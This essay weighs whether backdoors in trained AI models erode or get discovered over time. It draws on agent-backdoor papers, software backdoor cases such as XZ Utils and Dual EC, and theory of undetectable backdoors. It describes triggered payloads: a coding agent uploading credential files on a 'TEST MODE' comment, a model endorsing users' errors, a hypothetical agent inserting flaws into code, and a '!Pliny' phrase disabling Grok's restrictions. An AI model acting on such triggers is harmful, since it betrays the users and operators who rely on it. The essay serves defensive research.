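# Does Time Favor the Defender or the Hidden Adversary in Trained AI Models?

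## What is a backdoor in a trained model, and what could time change?

A backdoor is behavior that someone has hidden in a program or AI model so that it appears only under conditions they chose. People who secure ordinary software often assume that enough people looking for long enough will find a backdoor. This is less clear for AI models, whose behavior comes from numbers set during training that nobody can read as code.

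A coding agent is a language model that writes terminal commands, which the software around it runs. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave one a backdoor in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. When the agent opens a short test script, its next command normally runs that script. If one line of the script ends with a comment reading TEST MODE, the agent instead uploads a file named .env, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys, to an attacker's server. The comment has no effect on the script itself, and a colleague who noticed it would probably take it for a leftover from debugging.

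The comment is the trigger, the input pattern or situation that activates the backdoor. The upload is the payload, what the model does when the trigger is present. Both can take other forms. In the worked example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests the wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the desired answer to agree with the user. The trained model corrects users' mistakes unless the phrase appears, in which case it endorses them.

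Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. The false triggering rate (FTR) is the share of clean inputs, those without the trigger, on which it produces the payload anyway. In the notation of Zhan and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x\oplus\delta)=a^*]\big],\qquad \mathrm{FTR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x)=a^*]\big]$$

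Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ a clean input, $x\oplus\delta$ the same input with the trigger added, and $a^*$ the payload. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the output is the payload and 0 otherwise, so each formula is an average over test cases. An agent that uploaded credentials in every session would have both an ASR and a false triggering rate of 100 percent, and its owner would soon catch it. An attacker therefore wants a high ASR, a false triggering rate near zero, and a model that does its ordinary work as well as it did before the backdoor was added.

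An ASR also means little unless we know how successes were counted. Zhan and colleagues let the agent respond once to each triggered input. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, let it respond 32 times in their main measurements and count a success if any response contains the payload. They chose this rule because a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. If each response has an independent 2 percent chance of containing the payload, the ASR is 2 percent under the first rule and about 48 percent under the second.

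*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes rarity in its definition of a trigger, because users would grow suspicious if the trigger were common in normal operation. But a trigger can be rare in the world at large and still be routine at the target. Hu and colleagues study file paths that contain a particular company's name. Such paths seldom appear elsewhere, but on that company's own machines the victims supply them in the course of their work, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything.

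### Weights, and how a developer makes them

A language model consists of weights and code, as Microsoft explained in a February 2026 post on scanning models for backdoors. The weights are "large tables of numbers", and the code uses them to turn input text into output text. Tampering with the code produces a familiar kind of malware, which existing scanners look for. An attacker can instead change the weights, which leaves the code clean but in effect teaches the model one more conditional rule, of the form "on this phrase, do that". The rule stays inactive until the phrase appears.

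A model's weights are numbers that start out more or less random. Training adjusts them in small steps, each of which brings the model's output a little closer to some target. Developers train a model in stages, and the order matters because a backdoor introduced at one stage has to persist through all the later ones.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, much of which developers scrape from public websites. The resulting model can continue a text but isn't yet a good assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains it further on example inputs and desired outputs. For a coding agent, these may be records of tasks that an agent completed successfully. In preference training, someone picks the better of two answers, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Reinforcement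 learning (RL) requires only a score. The model attempts a task, a grader or an automatic test assigns a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely.

These stages overlap in practice. In the pipeline Vassilev and colleagues use as their illustration, human comparisons train a separate reward model, which then provides the scores for RL. Hu and colleagues train their agents directly on the comparisons and use RL only for terminal tasks whose results a program can check.

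A developer may then use distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs or output probabilities, often to get a smaller and cheaper model. Once a model is deployed, or put into live use, its weights may stay fixed for a while, but the text it receives, the tools around it, and the standing instructions its operator puts before each conversation keep changing. Eventually a successor replaces the model. The successor might be the old weights with more training, a student of the old model, or the product of a fresh pretraining run, and there is no reason to expect a backdoor to carry over equally well in each case.

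One company doesn't have to do all of this. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its Composer 2 model on another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, adding more pretraining, a short round of SFT and a large amount of RL. Such a company controls everything that happens to the weights after it receives them, but has to trust the original developer about what happened before.

### Who could plant a backdoor, and what they control afterward

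The weakest attacker worth considering is someone who posts text on the web. In Hu and colleagues' setting, this person can contribute a small share of the pretraining documents and do nothing else. They don't know the model's architecture, the rest of the data, or how the developer will train and deploy the agent. Dave Banerjee, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the tactic "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or gets selected for training. Even if it does, the developer could still train the poison out during several later stages, knowingly or not.

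Even this attacker keeps some control later on. They can put the trigger on pages that agents are likely to read. More importantly, Hu and colleagues' payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The association between trigger and command stays as training left it, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time without touching the model.

A model supplier can do much more before release than after it. In the case Zhan and colleagues consider, the supplier can shape the weights freely and knows what kind of work the customer will use them for, but never sees the customer's training data and cannot control the customer's SFT and RL. After release, the supplier can still place a trigger where the finished agent may come across it, such as in a file in a code repository. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) adds two related attackers: a data vendor who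 sells poisoned training records, and someone who tampers with the environment in which the developer collects the records but never touches the records themselves.

Attackers can also be insiders, or intruders who have stolen an insider's access. Most data for the stages after pretraining comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally takes this kind of access. Banerjee points out that the same access lets an attacker study the data filters and write examples that will pass them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports a method for editing a backdoor directly into stored weights without retraining, so an insider may not need training data at all. A change of date could serve as the trigger. A compromised account, development pipeline or storage system would provide the necessary access, so training a model in-house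 doesn't remove the risk. Microsoft had not seen any attackers using the technique.

An insider's control after planting a backdoor depends on how long their access lasts. An insider who still has access when the next version ships could plant the backdoor again, and might hear about an investigation before it produced results. Neither the web poster nor the supplier has comparable control.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* includes a misaligned AI system among the possible attackers, acting alone or with people. Backdoor-like behavior can also arise without an attacker. Banerjee describes how xAI's Grok 4 trained on posts from X that were full of one researcher's published tricks for defeating safety restrictions. Typing "!Pliny", after the researcher's pseudonym, was then enough to switch the restrictions off. No one appears to have intended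 this, so it isn't strictly a backdoor, though it behaved like one.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the standard threat as one in which the attacker chooses both the trigger and the behavior at training time. Someone who edits stored weights makes the same two choices at the time of the edit. With a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, the model itself would determine when and how to act.

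### Erosion, discovery and use

After a backdoored model is deployed, "time" can refer to at least three processes, which people tend to conflate when they say time favors one side.

Erosion is the weakening of a backdoor by later changes to the model, whether or not anyone knew the backdoor was there. For example, a training step that improves bug fixing also changes weights that the link between trigger and payload depends on. This might weaken the link, strengthen it or leave it as it was. Persistence is how much of the backdoor's effect remains, and researchers usually measure it by testing the ASR again after the change. Erosion only happens if the model changes, so a file of weights that sits untouched on a disk for five years still contains the same backdoor.

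Discovery is the point at which a defender learns that a particular model contains a backdoor. Knowing that models in general can have backdoors doesn't count, and neither does a published detection method that nobody has run on that model. Discovery doesn't remove the backdoor, and if the weights are public, people who haven't heard about the discovery will keep running copies.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) divides a backdoor attack into an injection phase, in which the adversary corrupts the model, and an activation phase, in which the adversary supplies an input containing the trigger. Years could pass between the two phases. To use the backdoor, the adversary has to get the trigger to the right copy of the model while that copy has access to something valuable.

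Elapsed time is a poor measure of whether a backdoor will erode, be discovered or be used. Erosion depends on further training, discovery on inspection, and use on contact with triggers. If thousands of people probe a model every day but its owner never updates it, there are many chances to discover the backdoor but none for training to erode it. If a company retrains its private model every week and never audits it, training has many chances to erode the backdoor, but no one is looking for it.

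A backdoor can therefore fade without anyone finding it. Suppose a developer buys a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on its own code until the ASR is practically zero. The developer is safe for now but doesn't know the model had a backdoor. It will probably buy from the same supplier again, and the supplier's other customers, who may not have fine-tuned their models, get no warning.

Partial fading, however, can make discovery harder. At the ASR of 2 percent from earlier, and again assuming independent attempts, a tester who happens to find the right trigger and tries it ten times has only about an 18 percent chance of seeing the payload at least once. An adversary with 200 opportunities has about a 98 percent chance of at least one success. Partial fading therefore hurts the tester more than the adversary, at least when the adversary can keep trying.

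Discovery can also come too late. Banerjee imagines a coding agent in late 2028 that slips subtle flaws into software whenever it detects signs of an American codebase. Foreign intelligence services exploit the flaws on a large scale, and the developer's researchers find out nine months later. By then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, so everything the agent worked on in the meantime is suspect. Banerjee doubts that this particular backdoor would last so long, because one that fires across all American code gives testers many chances to catch it before release. He worries more about a backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase that the attackers insert into a few codebases they have already penetrated. A backdoor that fires more often can reach more targets, but it also leaves more evidence.

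Counting the share of backdoors that somebody eventually finds would score the nine-month case as a success for the defender, which can't be right. A more useful test is what an adversary loses by waiting. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that at time $t$ the backdoor still works and no defender knows about it, and let $v(t)$ be what a successful use would be worth to the adversary at that time. As long as the adversary hasn't struck, time favors the defender if the product $p(t)\,v(t)$ falls as $t$ grows, and it favors the adversary if the product holds steady or rises. (This treats "works" as a yes-or-no matter, although an ASR comes in degrees.)

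Erosion and discovery both lower $p(t)$, and replacing the model with one that doesn't inherit the backdoor immediately reduces it to zero. But $v(t)$ may well rise, since organizations tend to give an agent more permissions and install it in more places once they trust it. If $p$ halves over a year while $v$ triples, the adversary has done better by waiting, even though the backdoor is more likely to have failed or been discovered.

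None of this applies to an adversary who attacks on the day of release. Erosion of the backdoor may still cut short a series of attacks, but otherwise the defender can only try to shorten the time between the backdoor's first use and its discovery. How much that helps depends on whether anyone can still determine which systems the agent touched.

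## Are backdoors in ordinary software eventually found?

In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond summed up the case for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The argument behind the slogan is good. An attacker has to choose a backdoor's form when planting it, knowing only how reviewers work at that time. Reviewers can return to the same code every year with better tools, and only one of them has to find the backdoor once. A single fix can then go out to everyone who runs the program. If reviewers have even a small, steady chance of finding the backdoor each year, the chance that it stays hidden shrinks toward zero.

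The chance of discovery may not be steady, though. Reviewers can lose interest in old code, or all look in the same places. Nearly all the data concern accidental flaws, which are mistakes that happen to leave an opening for an attacker. A competent backdoor is designed to get past reviewers, so it ought to be harder to find by reading the code. But it also has an author, whose colleagues can reveal it or whose files can leak. The data on accidental flaws are therefore only a rough baseline for backdoors, and it isn't obvious whether to adjust it up or down.

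### How long a privately known flaw stays private

The best-known baseline is Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), an analysis of zero-days published for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's vendor doesn't know about. Zero-days are hard to study because the people who know about them keep them secret, but RAND got access to the stock of a private group that develops exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws). The stock covered more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), and the median time to turn a flaw into a working exploit was 22 days.

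Ablon and Bogart checked whether and when each flaw had become public. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. This method counts a flaw that was still secret after eight years as having lasted at least eight years, whereas a simple average would either leave it out or treat it as if it had just become public.

The mean life expectancy came out at 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter were still secret after 9.5. Almost 40 percent of the whole set remained publicly unknown when the study appeared, and no characteristic of a flaw indicated whether its life would be long or short, as Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed* reported. Ablon and Bogart also estimated a collision rate, which Ablon, in her slides for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*,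 defines as the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. For a typical stockpile it was about 5.7 percent in a year. (Converting these figures to a yearly hazard rate takes some further assumptions.)

Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years* defines "life expectancy" as the time between a flaw's first private discovery and its public disclosure. The 6.9-year figure therefore underestimates how long the flaws existed, because it excludes the time before the group found them. It may also overestimate how long only the group knew about them, since a foreign intelligence service could find the same flaw and tell no one. The flaws all came from one group, which presumably kept those it expected to be useful.

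This unusual way of measuring time suits planted backdoors, because someone who plants one is in much the same position as RAND's exploit developers. Both know a secret and wait to see whether anyone else will find it. By that analogy, an adversary who needs a backdoor to stay hidden for a year or two has decent odds, and one who needs ten years has poor but far from hopeless odds.

### Does searching use up the flaws?

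The belief in eventual discovery also assumes that as people find and fix flaws, fewer remain. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that the evidence showed this. He wrote that we would expect all the effort spent on finding and patching holes to noticeably improve software quality. The data he examined could not rule out that people were finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, as they would if the supply were barely shrinking.

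Rescorla argued on a cryptography mailing list that if a well-meaning researcher finds a bug and tells no one, there is no reason to expect any intrusions from it. Attackers must first find the bug independently or learn of it from someone's disclosure. If they are unlikely to find it independently, publishing may do more harm than good, because some users won't install the patch.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a reply in the same thread, Simon (2004) rejected the premise, which would require no correlation between the bugs he found and the bugs others were likely to find. His experience was "very much the opposite." Rescorla answered that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. Most of the dispute depends on how often searchers find the same bugs. If they do so regularly, the pool within their reach must be fairly small, and fixing those bugs shrinks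 it further. The pool is large if they keep finding different ones, and any particular flaw can then go unfound for a long time.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, looked for depletion in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, including reviewing its code. They traced each reported vulnerability to the version that introduced it, over 7.5 years and fifteen releases. About 61 percent of the lines in the latest version were "foundational", meaning that they predated the study's first version and hadn't been altered since, and 62 percent of the reported vulnerabilities were also foundational. They found strong statistical evidence that the reporting rate for this old code was falling, which is what depletion predicts. But it fell slowly. The median foundational vulnerability lasted at least 2.6 years from the start of the study.

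Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the analysis to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with time, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors did. Evidence from other projects is less encouraging. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, reasoned that fixes should become rarer if flaws were running out, but they found no such decline in 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat. In open-source projects more generally, about a third of the security flaws that developers fix have been in the code for over three years.

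*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) measured the time from a product's release to the disclosure of its first four vulnerabilities. The first discovery tends to take longer than later ones, a pattern the paper calls the honeymoon effect. This is the result that fits worst with a simple picture of depletion, in which searchers work through a supply of bugs from easiest to hardest and so find the first one fastest. *Blood in the Water* (Clark, Blaze and Smith) describes the effect as pronounced across virtually every kind of widely used software.

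A plausible explanation is that people need time to learn a system before they can break it. Clark and colleagues concluded from a decade of data that factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. In other words, the chance of discovery in a given year depends heavily on who is looking and what they already know. A product that its maker replaces every few months could spend most of its life in the honeymoon period.

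### What AI changed in 2026

Searches for software flaws, and perhaps the number of searchers, jumped in 2026. Public databases give each disclosed flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 of them for the year by November 13. A separate counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found similar growth, from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August.

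Attackers exploit very few of these flaws. The share has dropped to 1.4 percent from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023, according to The Next Web. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, of which attackers had exploited 14, a similar share. But the total number of exploited flaws rose. Google's researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

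Fixes have not kept pace with discoveries. In April the AI developer Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model so they can search critical software for flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks the project's public ledger. Between September 8 and November 2, findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966, while those marked "fixed" rose from 202 to 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the "fixed" count understates the repairs, because Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 findings for which maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, have released a patch. That is under 2 percent of all findings and about 12 percent of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step.

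Curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, shows how this affects maintainers. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the project used to get nonsense reports and now gets large numbers of good ones. These rarely come with a fix, and each takes hours to days to assess. AI may not relieve this bottleneck as easily as it created it. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious flaws. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without breaking something else. Newer models have come out since, so I would not rely on the exact success rate.

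The most relevant change for a hidden adversary is in rediscovery, the question Rescorla and Simon left open. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time vendors get before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws, partly because a bug one model can find is "increasingly likely to be found by another." Duplicates in the Glasswing ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in eight weeks, according to VulnCheck, which is consistent with this claim.

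A test by the security company Echo seems to contradict it. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo had three models from different developers scan the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Only one appeared on all three models' lists, 20 appeared on two, and 100 appeared on just one.

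By those numbers, rediscovery was more common than the headline suggests. The three lists have 143 entries in total (100 + 2×20 + 3×1), and 43 of them also appear on at least one other list. So if one model found an issue, there was about a 30 percent chance that at least one of the other two found it as well. That is far above RAND's figure of 5.7 percent for a year, and it came from a single round of scanning, but Echo's potential issues are probably much easier to find than a professional group's zero-days.

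The same numbers also imply a large remainder. Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from how many they saw once and how many they saw twice. Applied to Echo's three searches, the standard formula gives

$$121+\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{100^2}{2\cdot 20}\approx 288,$$

which is a rough lower bound, because some issues are harder to find than others. On that estimate, three strong models together missed more than half of what was there. Both sides of the 2004 dispute therefore get something: searchers do collide, and the pool is still far from empty.

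### Planted and suspected backdoors

None of these counts separates sabotage from mistakes, so for planted backdoors we have to fall back on individual cases.

The backdoor found fastest was in XZ Utils, compression tools that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began submitting useful changes in 2021 and gradually gained the authority to publish releases. Version 5.6.0, released on February 24, 2024, contained a backdoor that affected remote logins on some systems and let the holder of a particular secret key run commands. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The build instruction that activated it was in the downloadable release archive but not in the public code repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

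Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor through a performance test rather than a code review. He noticed that logins on a test system were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to the compression library and published his findings on March 29, five weeks after the release and before the affected versions had reached most stable Linux distributions. The case supports the view that backdoors get found when many people can read the code, since Freund needed open code to trace the delay. But he noticed the delay only because the attacker's sloppy engineering made the backdoor slow, and a faster one might well have lasted.

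Dual EC DRBG took much longer. It is a random number generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardized in 2006. It keeps a secret number $s_i$ and uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added and multiplied by whole numbers. At each step it computes

$$r_i=x(s_iQ),\qquad s_{i+1}=x(s_iP),$$

where $x$ takes a point's first coordinate. The generator outputs $r_i$ with 16 bits removed and keeps $s_{i+1}$ for the next round. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed what would follow if whoever chose the points knew a number $d$ with $P=dQ$. That person could try all 65,536 values of the missing bits, recover the point $s_iQ$, and multiply it by $d$. The result is $s_iP$, which gives the next secret number and with it all future output.

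Outsiders could not tell whether such a person existed, because the points look the same whether or not someone kept $d$. The standard stayed in force until September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). NIST then advised against using the generator and withdrew it the following year. Cook (2026) states flatly in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA put a backdoor in it. Experts had identified the mechanism within about a year, but NIST withdrew the standard only after the leak six years later.

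Meanwhile, someone else had exploited the weakness. Juniper Networks had built Dual EC into the operating system of its firewalls, with its own value of $Q$. In 2012 an intruder replaced that value with another, which was like changing the lock on a back door. Juniper announced in December 2015 that an internal code review had found unauthorized code. Outside researchers compared the repaired version with earlier ones and worked out what had changed. The substitution changed a single constant and had lasted about three years in a security product.

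In the third case, the NSA was cleared of planting a backdoor. NIST's standard elliptic curves, published in 2000, depend on "seed" numbers that the NSA supplied without explanation. People feared that the agency had tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. According to the best available story, an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas had made the seeds from a joke phrase, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise." People spent years trying to guess the phrase. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal model had found the seeds' real source in under half an hour.

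The seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the current time. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) rewrote the procedure and reproduced the published seeds, including the one for the widely used P-256 curve, which came from a timestamp of August 16, 1997. About half of the valid seeds the procedure generates never appeared in the standard, and he can't explain why.

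He argues that this doesn't matter much. The best attack proposed required choosing among about $2^{70}$ seeds. Two years contain roughly $2^{26}$ seconds, and allowing the first 16 candidates for each second gives $2^{30}$ seeds, about a trillion times too few. A backdoor is now very implausible. It still took 26 years to answer the question, even though anyone could download the numbers. This was partly because the people looking had all followed the same mistaken recollection, and having many searchers helps less when they share a wrong assumption.

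### The backdoors missing from the record

Because of survivorship bias, we can't use these cases to estimate what share of backdoors people eventually find. A backdoor enters the record only when someone finds it, so the recorded discovery rate would be 100 percent however many remained hidden. Suppose attackers plant 100 backdoors, and defenders find 40 after an average of three years but never find the other 60. The public record would contain only those 40, with an average life of three years.

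Recent cases also overrepresent backdoors that were found quickly. A backdoor planted in early 2024 can be in the record at the end of 2026 only if someone found it in under three years. The XZ backdoor was short-lived, but we would see such cases even if most backdoors planted in the same month stayed hidden for decades.

Ablon and Bogart avoided part of this bias by starting from a private stock of zero-days. Threatpost's *Zero days have staying power* quotes Ablon saying that their study of zero-days was the first that did not rely on invented data or already discovered vulnerabilities. Their set still contains only flaws that one skilled group found. Researchers have no comparable stock of planted backdoors to sample, because an intelligence agency would have to release its records.

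There is also a bias in the other direction, because a reviewer who rejects a suspicious change before release may put it down to incompetence and never report it. Missing these failed attempts would make backdoors look more dangerous than they are. I doubt this offsets the effect of undiscovered backdoors, but nobody can measure either group.

### What made discovery possible

Readable source code helped most once someone already suspected a problem. Freund could trace a slow login to the responsible library, and other people could then analyze the backdoor in public. Reading helped much less with Dual EC or the curve seeds. The suspicious part there was a number whose purpose nobody could see by looking at it, and trained models consist almost entirely of such numbers.

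Comparing versions helped reveal backdoors even where the source was closed. The XZ release archive differed from the repository it was supposedly built from, and Juniper's repaired firewall software differed from the previous version in a constant that there was no innocent reason to change. Both differences were small enough for a person to check. Attackers also compare versions, and Google's researchers think it possible that AI is helping them compare patched and unpatched software so they can exploit a flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

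It also mattered that the programs behaved the same way each time. Freund could repeat the slow login and watch which code ran, and Valsorda could enter a timestamp and get the same 20 bytes that the NSA had in 1997. A skeptic could check either claim without trusting the person who made it. Maintainers also rely on reproducibility when they sort through AI-written reports, since a report that nobody can reproduce remains unconfirmed.

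Finally, each discovery protected many users because they were running the same code. After Freund published his findings, administrators could tell from the version number whether a machine had the affected XZ release, and Linux distributions could return users to an older one. Juniper's customers could install a patch on the day of the announcement. If every copy had been different, each owner would have had to repeat the investigation on their own.

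## What makes model weights harder to inspect than code?

People found the software backdoors because they could read the mechanism, compare versions and repeat a test. A single fix could then protect every user. Some of these conditions hold for model weights much better than others.

The hardest part of inspecting weights is understanding what they do. Anyone who has the file can see every weight exactly, but each one is about as hard to interpret as the suspicious number in Dual EC. Researchers are learning to reverse-engineer parts of trained networks, but they can't yet recover all of a large model's rules.

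Two versions of a model's weights are easy to compare, but it is hard to learn much from the result. Subtracting one set of weights from another takes minutes, but ordinary full fine-tuning changes most of the weights a little, so a harmless update and a malicious one both look at first like huge tables of small changes. By contrast, Juniper's repaired firewall differed from the old one in a single constant. Checking a release against the material it supposedly came from would mean repeating the training run with the same data, code and random numbers. Few suppliers would hand these over, and a large run costs too much to repeat as a routine check.

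Tests of a model are almost as repeatable as tests of software. If the weights, the input and the random numbers used to choose each output stay fixed, so does the output, apart from small numerical differences between machines. A tester who has the trigger can therefore prove to a skeptic that the backdoor exists, but getting the trigger is difficult. Freund noticed slow logins without having the attacker's key, but a well-made model backdoor causes no symptoms on inputs that lack the trigger. Guessing won't help much either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years.

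Patching works only partly for models. Everyone who downloaded a public model has the same file, so they can tell whether their copy is affected from its checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file. But the developer has to retrain the model or go back to an older version, because the weights contain no faulty line to delete, and going back helps only if the older version is clean. Customers who have fine-tuned the model would lose their own training if they simply installed the replacement.

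### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These are practical obstacles, and better tools might remove them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) examines whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of inspection would reveal. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

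Suppose honest training produces a classifier $h$, while the dishonest firm produces $\tilde h$ and a key. The key lets its holder turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that $\tilde h$ classifies the other way. The trigger is therefore a small change calculated from the key, which need not be a fixed phrase. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ gives nearly the same results on both kinds of model:

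$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

Here $n$ measures the size of the problem, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in $n$. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. In the black-box version of the definition, the tester can only submit inputs and look at outputs, while in the white-box version the tester gets a complete description of the model, including every weight.

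Under this definition, a defender who works ten times as long still learns almost nothing. If detection took $2^{128}$ steps, a common security target in encryption, a billion machines each running a billion steps per second would need about ten trillion years.

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for producing signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. Seeing many valid signatures doesn't help an outsider produce a new one. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, which behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. This works for any classifier, and the proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

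Even someone who has the whole model cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not hide the signature check, and that person might well notice it because a loan model doesn't need one. Their proof of undetectability therefore covers only a customer who can query the model but not inspect it.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves white-box undetectability for much simpler models, networks with one hidden layer. A random number generator supplies the hidden layer's weights, and training sets only the output layer. The hidden units compute either cosines or ReLUs (a ReLU outputs zero whenever its input is negative). The attacker trains on the customer's data exactly as agreed and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them that the attacker can exploit with the key.

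For the cosine network, finding that pattern would be as hard as certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the hard problem is finding an unusually short step between two of them. For the ReLU network, the proof relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which here means finding a few coordinates along which noisy data vary slightly more than expected.

Rerunning the training would not expose such a backdoor, because an honest rerun with the same random numbers would produce the same model, backdoor included. The customer could instead supply the random numbers, or generate them jointly with the supplier, and demand proof that the supplier used them. This defense is reasonable when the supplier only provides computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the supplier also designs the training.

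The cosine backdoor's key is the same small change for every input, so an observer who sees what changed in one application can trigger the backdoor in any other. The signature backdoor doesn't have this problem, but a white-box inspector has a better chance of noticing it. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both undetectable to white-box inspection and impossible for observers to copy.

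They also considered a customer who trains the delivered model further. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights $\mathbf w$ in the direction that most quickly reduces a measure of error $\ell$. The theorem states that anyone can convert a network into a somewhat larger one, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and satisfies

$$\nabla \ell(\mathbf w)=0$$

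for every $\ell$. The idea is to store the weights redundantly, so that changing any one of them makes no difference to the output. Gradient descent then has no direction to move in and leaves the network, with any backdoor in it, exactly as it was.

However, a network that gradient descent cannot change also can't learn the customer's task, so the first attempt at fine-tuning would show that something was wrong. A backdoor that survives while the rest of the model learns would be more dangerous, and this theorem doesn't provide one. The paper left open whether the white-box undetectable backdoors can persist under gradient descent.

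### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

All the guarantees so far assume that the defender has limited computing power. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved a white-box result without this assumption in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. It covers networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightness values.

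Honest and backdoored models then differ by at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$ in total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any test could have in telling them apart, however long it ran. With $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, the bound is about 0.1 if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so a test could still do somewhat better than chance. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can find slight evidence of planting, though its advantage vanishes as $n/m$ grows.

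This kind of backdoor also gives the attacker limited power. The attacker's key is a change that can be added to any input to produce a quite different input with nearly the same output. In an experiment with pictures of clothing, the model's representation of an ankle boot was much closer to that of an altered version of the same boot than to that of a second boot. Such a backdoor might cause a false match in a recognition system, but it couldn't make a coding agent upload a password file.

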